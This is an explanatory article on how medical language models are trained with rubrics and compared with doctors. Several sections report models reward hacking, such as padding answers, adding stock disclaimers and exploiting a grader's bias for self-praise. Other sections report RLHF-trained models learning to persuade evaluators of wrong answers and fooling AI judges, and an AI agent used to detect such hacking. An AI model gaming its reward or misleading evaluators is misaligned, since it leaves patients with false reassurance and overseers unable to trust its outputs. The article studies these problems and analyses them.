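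The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities of the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Medical questions: base → trained | HealthBench: base → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
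| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

On the medical questions, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The judges were instructed to rate conciseness and to mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one, which may explain part of their preference for the base model. The lower rating for factual correctness is more worrying, although that scale counts errors, so a longer answer can score lower even if each of its claims is as reliable as before.

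The proposed explanation is that rubrics mostly reward a model for what its answer includes. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to inclusion criteria, such as naming three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor. Another 8.6% went to avoidance criteria, which require the answer to be free of errors or other unwanted content. In HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%.

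Many faults, like the false claim about fever in the knee example, are hard to list in advance. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer without understanding the case.

For a given question, versions of the model that met more inclusion criteria also tended to make more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims. They can still do harm, because one false reassurance can keep a patient at home however many true statements surround it.

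These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test whether training a model on rubrics with more avoidance criteria would fix the problem. The researchers suggest that HealthBench's more balanced rubrics are consistent with the milder results there. That balance could help explain why judges given the rubric preferred the trained model less often on HealthBench. It can't explain why quality dropped less, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges who rated quality never saw them.

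### Do physicians' rubrics have the same problem?

The study's medical rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models, and include some criteria that few doctors would choose. One rubric, which *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full, concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. It requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section with a particular title, and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, but it also asks for a brief answer. A model that learns from rubrics like this to pad its answers might not do so with better ones.

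Two later studies suggest that the problem is not limited to machine-written rubrics. *MetaRubric* trained Qwen3-8B, another small model, on HealthBench using the physicians' criteria. Whether the grader was GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini, the reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. The graders' mistakes can therefore undermine rubrics written by physicians too.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested medical models with 4 billion parameters on physicians' criteria that it had kept out of training. When the same judge marked the same answers on both sets of criteria, the trained model did better than the untrained one on how much an answer covered, but worse on the physicians' criteria. Two judges from different model families also compared the answers without a rubric. Averaged over three training runs, one preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds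 of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. In one case, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters in reply to a message about a baby with a fever and still failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message.

The repeated runs matter because Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting. But both studies used small models and relied on other models as judges, and those judges may share blind spots. The physicians' criteria could expose the problem here because they were not used in training.

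### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is a stronger grader. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, overall quality fell by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale with a stronger grader, compared with 2.26 with a weaker one, as judged by GPT-5.4 without a rubric. The answers still got worse because a better grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

Yang and colleagues make the rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step and using the remaining ones to mark all the answers to a question. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

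On average, this leaves the direction of training unchanged, but it adds noise to the lead that each answer has over the others in its group. In a simplified version, the variance of that noise is

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Here f is the share of criteria left out, wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and δₖ is how far the verdict on the answer lies from the group's average. If each δ is 1, an answer that leads by 6 points because of a single criterion contributes 36 to the sum, while an answer with the same lead from three 2-point criteria contributes 12. The model therefore learns less reliably from an answer that is ahead on one criterion than from one that is ahead on several. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results. The method also treats a lead gained by a trick the same as a lead gained on a criterion that deserves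 its weight, so it would sometimes leave out the criterion for urgently referring the man with the swollen knee.

Researchers trained models on RubricHub's medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the models' answers to HealthBench Hard. When training used all the criteria, the largest model's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. Leaving out about half the criteria, called dropout, barely changed the peak, to 31.5%, but raised the later average to 30.1%. In science, dropout raised the later average from 50.4% to 57.4%.

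The largest medical gain, 3 points, is less certain. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with it. The researchers trained a second model with the same kind of dropout only in this setting, and it averaged 23.1%, no better than without dropout. The stronger judge also used a rubric throughout, so the study doesn't show whether dropout improves answers in ways that rubrics miss.

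Because dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak, a developer could do about as well by stopping at the right moment. The difficulty is knowing when, since the training score keeps rising. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could show when quality peaks, but it costs at least 20 times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need another judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and the program calculates how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric:

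gap = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)]

As in the earlier formulas, π is the probability the model assigns to answer y given question x. The average is per token. The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the model's ordinary answers come to resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric. In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97.

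In the same experiment, the untrained model earned 75% of the available marks from the panel on medical questions when it could see the rubric, and 25% when it could not. Training under the weak grader never raised the score without the rubric above 38%. Much of the model's difficulty was therefore in working out which points a question called for, rather than in making them.

*MetaRubric* changes how the grader awards credit. The grader scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. The reply about the stent should then earn nothing on the criterion about asking where the patient lives, because it never asks. A separate limit lowers the reward for the whole answer if its claims lack support. In principle, this would penalise a false claim that no criterion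 mentions, although the grader still has to recognise it as false.

Removing these checks lowered one small model's accuracy score on HealthBench Hard from 13.02 to 11.80 in a single training run. Dr. GRPO, another version of the training algorithm, scored 13.28 in the same comparison, so it isn't clear that the full method is better for this model. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training, which a developer could combine with dropout.

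Developers can also look for signs of reward hacking in the record of a training run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave graders biases, such as extra marks for an answer that praises itself. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On HealthBench, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8% to 47.4%, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1%.

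The researchers then gave the training records to an AI agent without telling it about the biases. The agent could compare answers from different stages and run calculations. It detected the hacking in all six runs and placed the start within 16 steps in five of them. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The biases were artificial and came one at a time, whereas a real grader may have several at once. Wang and colleagues note that their agent detects hacking but doesn't fix it.

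The evidence for all these remedies is still narrow. Gupta and Joshi found that most methods had been tested against only one kind of error. They counted just seven studies that used actual training to test a defence against errors that a model can learn to trigger. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### Wrong answers that convince people

People also approve of wrong answers, so replacing the grader with a person doesn't remove the problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this in question answering and programming, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn human approval. That reward is imperfect, and the model learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

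The researchers then rewarded the model only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. It became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect reward. In question answering, the model's explanations were often unconvincing because the reward did nothing to improve them, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence was better justified. The persuasiveness therefore seems to come from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

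A model giving medical advice might tell a runner with leg pain that a clot is very unlikely because the pain began after a hill run and her leg isn't swollen. The explanation is clear and sounds like a doctor's. A reviewer who hasn't thought to ask about recent long flights, which raise the risk of a clot, may well approve it, and training would then make such explanations more common.

It is still uncertain whether expertise protects against this. The 2024 comparison changed the reward but not the evaluators' expertise, and neither of its tasks was medical. A doctor should be better than a layperson at spotting a false statement about clots, but may be no better at noticing that an answer omits a question most doctors also forget to ask. The Stony Brook physicians' preference for the model's discharge summaries was a poor guide to safety, although nothing suggests that the summaries misled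 them.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained models against AI judges that reason before deciding. The models learned to write answers that fooled both those judges and the stronger judge used to check them. Human experts may be harder to fool, but when a rubric sets the reward, they often don't read the answers being rewarded.

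## How trained models compare with doctors

Researchers disclosed how they trained the small models described so far, which made it possible to trace what each kind of feedback changed. Companies disclose much less about how they train publicly used models, but several studies have compared those models with doctors on the same cases. The models now outperform doctors in many of these comparisons. These results don't show how much doctors' feedback helped, because a model can also improve through more pretraining, better general reasoning or access to medical search tools.

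### Doctors' answers on HealthBench

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes an early comparison that OpenAI published alongside HealthBench in 2025. Some physicians wrote their own replies to the benchmark's conversations, and others edited a model's drafts. In the first round, from September 2024, the unaided physicians scored lowest, and editing improved the models' drafts. By April 2025, The Decoder reports, unedited replies from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians.

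OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally answer medical questions by writing chatbot replies. The format matters because the score depends on how many of the listed items a reply covers. Under the invented rubric for the runner with the sore calf, a doctor who wrote only "You need a scan today" would earn none of the 16 points, although the scan would find her clot. A page about calf strains that also named the warning signs would earn 11 points.

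### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, in which clinicians ask the questions. It has 525 cases covering consultations, documentation and medical research, each with a rubric written by physicians. OpenAI also had doctors answer the cases, with unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores.

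| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 (xAI) | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free product for health professionals in the United States, combines OpenAI's current models with a search function that draws on millions of peer-reviewed sources. GPT-5.4 beat the doctors by 15.3 points inside this product but by only 4.4 points outside it, so about 70% of the lead depended on the product. OpenAI may have done further training for the product that it hasn't described, but the tools and set-up are the more obvious explanation. In 355 cases, three doctors each named the sources that a good answer should cite. ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than the doctors who wrote answers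 did, probably also because of its tools and set-up.

A rubric can list more than any one doctor would think to write, so the doctors' score of 43.7 doesn't mean that they got more than half of the cases wrong. In ClinConsensus, for example, physicians' answers met about a third of other physicians' criteria.

The choice of cases probably put the models at a disadvantage. About a third came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural rate. This gives no reason to doubt the models' lead, but the scores don't show how well either models or doctors would do on a typical mix of questions.

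The test also adjusts scores for length, since a long answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. The adjustment should help doctors if they write less than chatbots. But it penalizes useful detail as well as padding, and a different penalty would produce different gaps between doctors' and chatbots' scores.

OpenAI built the test, the product and three of the six models in the table. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that the test's grader was GPT-5.4, so the winning model marked its own answers. One version of their own system, which runs on Google's Gemini models, scored 61.7 when GPT-5.4 marked it and 67.7 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. That difference between graders is larger than GPT-5.4's lead over the doctors outside the product.

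How testers present a case can matter just as much. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician sends a follow-up message, such as a request for a table of the foods allowed on a diet mentioned earlier. A standard testing program gives the model only the last message, so the model has to make the table without knowing which diet it is for. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave their system the whole conversation, its score rose by 5.0 points with one grader and 6.3 with another. They note that OpenAI hasn't documented which method it used for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

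### What a general model can do with tools

Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system, MDIA, shows how well a general model can do on this test without fine-tuning. It first gathers information with 14 medical tools, including a search of the research literature and a check for drugs that are dangerous given the patient's condition. It then sends the case to a general reasoning step or to one with extra instructions on digestive, eye or neurological problems. Further steps write and check the reply.

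MDIA scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader. In OpenAI's comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which does the reasoning in MDIA, scored 43.8 without the tools. MDIA's set-up seems to add almost 19 points, which is more than the gap between the doctors and ChatGPT for Clinicians.

There are good reasons to discount this result. Both researchers work for TietAI, the company that makes MDIA. MDIA's 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians is uncertain, because MDIA's score has a standard error of about 2.3 points and OpenAI published no standard error for its product. More importantly, the researchers developed MDIA over many versions while scoring it on the same 525 cases, so no cases were held out for a final test.

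MDIA's instructions appear to include some of the physicians' criteria. They mention that a 2017 update from the American Heart Association dropped the antibiotic clindamycin for preventing a heart infection. The paper lists the same update among the rubric points that the underlying model didn't reliably get right. The developers had studied where the system lost points and added specialist instructions in response. MDIA was not fine-tuned, but it still benefited from expert feedback through the developers' prompts.

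### OpenAI's panel and the newest models

OpenAI's June 2026 comparison avoids some of these problems. A panel of physicians judged replies from models and from other doctors. The comparison used what OpenAI calls representative health conversations, which were closer to everyday use than the cases in HealthBench Professional.

The panel reviewed 3,500 responses, including those from doctors and older models. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the free version of ChatGPT at the time, above the doctors on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helping people make health decisions. It also found that the model missed warning signs, ignored local circumstances and failed to ask for needed context less often than the doctors did. The finding about asking for context is the most relevant to judgement, because the doctors in the runner's case went wrong by failing to ask.

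OpenAI doesn't say whether the reviewers knew which replies came from doctors, how often they disagreed, or how long the replies were. A chatbot's tidy and thorough style may account for part of the reviewers' preference for its replies. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*, the model scored highest, at 89.9%, for following instructions, which probably depends less on medical judgement than accuracy does. The panel's ratings also can't show how often everyone overlooked the same question.

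*InclusionMed* (2026) reran HealthBench Professional, the harder test, with 22 models, including newer ones. It marked each model eight times on every case and combined the results with those from four other tests. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest combined score, 49.1, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 48.9 and GPT-6 Astra at 45.1. These scores can't be compared with the doctors' 43.7 because they average five tests, some of which are much stricter. One sets the model tasks in an electronic health record and gives no credit for a case unless the model passes every check.

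The ten highest-ranked models on HealthBench Professional all scored higher on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions. They also tended to do worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at assessing and diagnosing patients. Similarly, in ClinAlign, training on physicians' rubrics improved the quality of responses more than it improved multi-step reasoning. The lower scores on clinical decisions could also mean that those rubrics are harder to satisfy, since the comparison is between models and not with doctors.

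*InclusionMed* left the original HealthBench out of its index because the benchmark no longer distinguished between eight leading models well enough. The 2025 comparison with physicians therefore provides little evidence about differences between current models.

### Emergency patients in Boston

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), from Harvard, Stanford and other institutions, tested an OpenAI model on the records of patients randomly selected from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The journal *Science* published the final version in April 2026, without the word "superhuman" in the title.

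OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians listed likely diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit: triage on arrival, the first assessment by a doctor, and admission to the hospital. They worked only from the electronic records available at each stage, without seeing the patient. Two other physicians then scored how close each list came to the correct diagnosis, without knowing who had written it. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, they answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time.

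The published version covers 76 cases. At triage, o1 identified the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians, according to epocrates. By admission, when much more was known, the figures were 81% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the physicians, according to SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests*.

The sample is small for comparing individuals. If o1 and the better doctor had assessed different patients, the 12-point gap between them at triage would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The actual margin of error is probably narrower because they assessed the same patients. At admission, that doctor was only one or two patients behind o1. The study is good evidence that o1 was at least roughly as good as these two doctors at this task, and weaker evidence that it was better than both.

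The task also covered only part of what emergency doctors do. Brodeur and colleagues point out that decisions in an emergency department are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, rather than which diagnosis is correct. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", because the model had given second opinions on diagnosis and had not managed patients in real time.

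Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Michigan Public in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". But he told Narang (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, that deploying such a model doesn't by itself make a difference to patient care.

### Doctors working with a model

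Brodeur and colleagues also gave an earlier version of the model, o1-preview, written cases from two randomised trials. Those trials had tested whether GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions by comparing doctors who used it along with their usual resources to doctors who used only the usual resources. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied how 50 doctors made diagnoses. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* studied how 92 doctors made management decisions, meaning decisions about tests and treatment.

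The table shows the median scores, including those of both models working alone.

| Who answered | Diagnosis (six cases) | Management (five cases) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 42% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 34% |

The reference standard for management was a set of rubrics that 25 physicians had developed by consensus. In a statistical model, o1-preview scored an estimated 49 points higher than doctors using their usual resources, with a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 66. For diagnosis, the estimated lead was 20 points, but the interval ran from just below zero to 41. Brodeur and colleagues write in the preprint that the model showed superhuman abilities in all their experiments, which is more than these figures support. In another set of cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing dangerous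 diagnoses that should not be missed, although it scored much higher on a scale for documenting reasoning.

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that the large gap in management can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than the physicians. The study's design gives some grounds for caution. The doctors' marks came from the earlier trial, while two physicians marked o1-preview's answers separately for the new study. The model gave five answers, one for each case, while the doctors with usual resources gave 199. A model can also gain marks on a rubric by listing many reasonable steps, whereas a doctor may write down only the ones they would take.

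Five cases are very few for estimating how good anyone is at management in general. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco were developing MDIA, one change to the system seemed to raise its score by 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 points on all 525. The gap for o1-preview is too large to be noise of that size, but its performance on five cases could still be unrepresentative.

The randomised parts of the trials instead tested whether doctors do better with a model's help. Access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' median score by 7 points in management and 2 in diagnosis. On diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors who had access to it, so they evidently didn't make full use of it. On management, GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.

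The model had help even when it was tested "alone". The researchers gave it a prepared prompt and a complete written case, for which someone had already gathered the relevant facts, while the doctors decided for themselves what to ask it. If the runner's case in such a test included her flight from Singapore, the model would easily suspect a clot, but the test wouldn't show whether it would have asked her about the flight.

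### The dispute over an essay in JAMA

These results are central to a dispute that reached the news in September 2026. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI working independently would probably do better at the cognitive parts of medicine than doctors, with or without its help. An article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), summarised their argument and the objections that *Wired* had reported.

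Emanuel and Khosla draw on hundreds of studies and say AI already outperforms doctors in five basic medical tasks. These include getting useful information from patients, making diagnoses, arranging tests and managing chronic illness. They expect the gap to grow as models improve and doctors lose skills by relying on them. They conclude that involving a doctor may eventually make care worse, because the doctor will sometimes override better advice from the model.

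John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, objected that some of the cited studies are simulations rather than the blinded experiments that medicine treats as its best evidence. He said that others contradict the conclusion drawn from them, and gave the example of a February article in *Nature* that he said found most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from a chatbot. He accepts that the tools have potential but wants doctors to direct their use.

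The AMA had already taken this position in August, before the September coverage, when its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported on an AMA framework that keeps doctors central to patient care.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The AMA's members would lose work if Emanuel and Khosla were right. Prasad acknowledges in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs* that Emanuel and Khosla profit from AI companies. He thinks their central claim could be true, including that doctors could make outcomes worse by overriding a model. But he points out that their argument is about the future and doesn't help doctors decide what to do now. Emanuel himself called the essay a prediction about four years ahead.

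Whyte's objection about simulations applies to much of the evidence above. HealthBench Professional and the two GPT-4 trials used written cases. The Boston study used real records and blinded reviewers, but no patient received treatment on o1's advice. It therefore supports the claim about diagnosis much better than the claim that independent AI would provide better care. It also doesn't support the claim about getting information from patients, since hospital staff had already collected that information.

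Evidence on combining doctors with AI is mixed. The diagnosis trial fits the essay's argument, because doctors with GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. But in the first HealthBench round, doctors' edits improved the models' drafts. A doctor's contribution seems to depend on how strong the model is and what the doctor is asked to do with it. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1 and o1-preview only without doctors, so their results can't show whether doctors would have improved or worsened those models' answers.

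### How much credit belongs to expert feedback

None of the comparisons above tests two copies of one model trained in the same way, except that only one learned from doctors' reviews. In such a test, if the copy that learned from the reviews did better against doctors on new cases, the reviews would explain the difference.

OpenAI attributes its progress in health to "advances in model capabilities and the physician-led work behind our health evaluations", but doesn't separate their effects. In its announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gives general credit to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so neither description shows what the doctors contributed.

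General models' results suggest that intensive clinical feedback isn't always necessary to match doctors on these tests. Without the clinical product, GPT-5.4 was only 1.1 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test OpenAI built. If hundreds of thousands of physician reviews had given OpenAI's model a large advantage, the gap might have been bigger. But Anthropic and Google may also pay doctors for feedback, so we can't use their models to judge how a model performs without it.

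The improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview also points to general ability. On the management cases, o1-preview scored 44 points higher than GPT-4 alone. OpenAI designed the o1 models for complex reasoning in general, and nothing in the study suggests that clinical training made the difference. Still, OpenAI's physicians may have contributed. *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* reports that they had been reviewing responses for two years by January 2026, so their work probably began before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

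A general model has also learned from experts through its pretraining text, which probably includes textbooks, guidelines and published case reports in which doctors explain their reasoning at length. That knowledge can go beyond memorised answers. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later, a difference that was not statistically significant. If much of a model's medical judgement comes from such text, its success is evidence against the need for paid reviews, but not against the value of doctors' expertise.

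The experiments with small models give the most direct estimate of what the reviews add. Physicians' work on the rubrics added 4.1 points on HealthBench in ClinAlign and 2.8 in the comparison by Gunjal and colleagues. Gains of that size would be comparable to the 4.4-point lead that GPT-5.4 had over the doctors when used outside the clinical product. But nobody knows whether they carry over to much larger models, which may already do most of what the rubrics would teach a small one.

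If doctors' answers score 43.7 and GPT-5.4's score 48.1, training the model to imitate the doctors' answers would probably lower its score. Doctors could still improve the model by comparing answers or writing criteria, because people can often recognise a good point they wouldn't have thought to make. A group of doctors can also put more into a rubric than any one of them would put into an answer.

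OpenAI could test this more directly than outside researchers can. It could train a version of one of its current models without the physicians' reviews and give both versions the same tools. Doctors who took no part in the reviews could then judge the answers to new cases without knowing which version wrote them.

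## Unfamiliar, ambiguous and incomplete cases

A model that handles common cases well can beat doctors on average but still fail when the usual pattern is misleading or an important fact is missing. Researchers have looked for this weakness by altering familiar exam questions, adding new facts to a case, and testing models on emergencies that don't look dramatic.

### Exam questions without the expected answer

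Suppose an exam question describes the runner's swollen calf and her flight from Singapore, and asks which test she needs. The options are an ultrasound scan of the leg, an X-ray of the knee, a blood test for gout and a breathing test. A model that has seen many such questions picks the ultrasound. The examiner then replaces that option with "None of the other answers". The model can still answer correctly if it understands why she needs an ultrasound, because it can rule out the other three tests. If it has mostly learned which options go with which descriptions, it may pick the most familiar one left.

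In a 2025 *JAMA Network Open* study, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford made this change to 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge. A clinician then checked whether the new option was the only correct answer, and 68 questions passed, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. Bedi told PsyPost that most models had struggled in earlier work with tasks that support clinical decisions, and that the team suspected these tasks needed more than pattern matching.

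The researchers tested six models and asked each to reason step by step, according to PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got 6 of the 68 altered questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Meta's Llama 26. It isn't clear whether these are all the errors or only the extra ones that the change caused. If they are all the errors, the three models were right on 91%, 74% and 62% of the altered questions. If they are only the extra errors, accuracy fell by about 9, 26 and 38 percentage points. Either way, DeepSeek coped much better than Llama, so the weakness is more severe in some language models than in others.

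The change also makes the questions harder in a way that has little to do with medicine. Answering an altered question means being sure that every option is wrong, rather than just finding the best one. Doctors might lose marks too, but the study did not compare the models with doctors.

All six models are now old. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on M-ARC, a related set of questions from a study of inflexible clinical reasoning. The average score was 36.8%, compared with 78.4% on MedQA. That average includes many small models, so it shows that M-ARC is hard but not how well the best models do. They also found that the order of the options influenced some models' answers, especially those of smaller models and Grok 4. The order shouldn't matter if answers depend only on the options' content.

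### How far a new fact should change an opinion

Script concordance tests come from medical education. *ER-Reason* (2025) explains that test-takers read a clinical scenario, a hypothesis and a new piece of evidence, then judge how much the evidence should change a clinician's belief in the hypothesis.

In an item about the runner, for example, her calf has ached since a hill run and the doctor is considering a clot. The test-taker then learns that the runner took a long flight last week, and rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. There is no single correct answer. In the usual scoring method, an answer's score is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

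Suppose that six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. An answer of +1 earns 6 ÷ 6 = 1 point, +2 earns 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, and 0 earns 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17. A doctor who answered like a randomly chosen member of this panel would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 77%. A score of 68% on such a test therefore doesn't mean the model was wrong about a third of the time.

Liam McCoy and colleagues built a test of 750 such questions from ten collections and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the scores of five models.

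| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

PcMED Project describes the human results without giving scores. On several of the exams, the reasoning models matched or outperformed students but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

The models typically gave too much weight to new facts. They chose the ends of the scale too often and gave weight to facts that should have made no difference. For example, if the new fact were that the runner had recently switched to decaffeinated coffee, nearly every expert would choose 0, and a model that chose +2 would probably score no points.

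An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, notes that o1-preview's weak result contrasts with its performance on other medical tests. The same model scored far above doctors on the management cases described earlier. Those cases gave credit for listing sensible steps, while a script concordance item gives credit only for the size of one adjustment. PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible when a case is uncertain. But o3, which also reasons step by step, had the highest score, so that can't be the whole explanation.

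The scoring gives attending physicians an advantage because the panel consists of people with similar training. A model that gave the flight more weight than the panel did would lose half a point, even if the records of thousands of patients showed that the panel underweighted it. On any one item, the test therefore can't distinguish overconfidence from a correct departure from expert opinion. It is harder to defend the models for changing their opinion in response to an irrelevant fact, because the fact's irrelevance doesn't depend on who is judging it.

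These results date from 2025, and it's unclear whether current models still trail experienced doctors on this test. Warner and colleagues' 2026 collection includes the public script concordance questions, but its overall rankings combine them with many other tests, so a high rank doesn't show that a newer model has stopped overreacting.

### Which emergencies make up the 52%

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues. The press reported that the system underestimated the urgency of more than half of emergencies. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes the basic design. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. Three physicians had independently rated the urgency of each case.

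The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. Each message asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor the problem at home.
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- D: go to the emergency department now.

The message also included instructions for the system to use only the information provided, state its confidence, and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

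*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the study's released data to show that the 52% refers to 33 of 64 responses, all from four cases. Two cases describe an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. One case in each pair includes measurements such as test results, and the other only symptoms and history. Many other serious cases allowed either C or D, so choosing C did not count as missing an emergency.

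In its 33 errors, ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma attack 28 times (88% of 32 responses) and the ketoacidosis 5 times (16% of 32). The 16 versions of each case are also nearly identical, so the 64 responses provide much less evidence than 64 different emergencies would. The result is good evidence that the system handled this asthma attack differently than the study's physicians would have, but it doesn't reliably show how often the system underestimates emergencies in general.

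ChatGPT Health also overestimated urgency in about 65% of its responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it sent none of these patients to the emergency department, but often gave them advice such as booking an appointment. Across a large population, that would take up doctors' time, though it is much less dangerous for the patient than a missed emergency.

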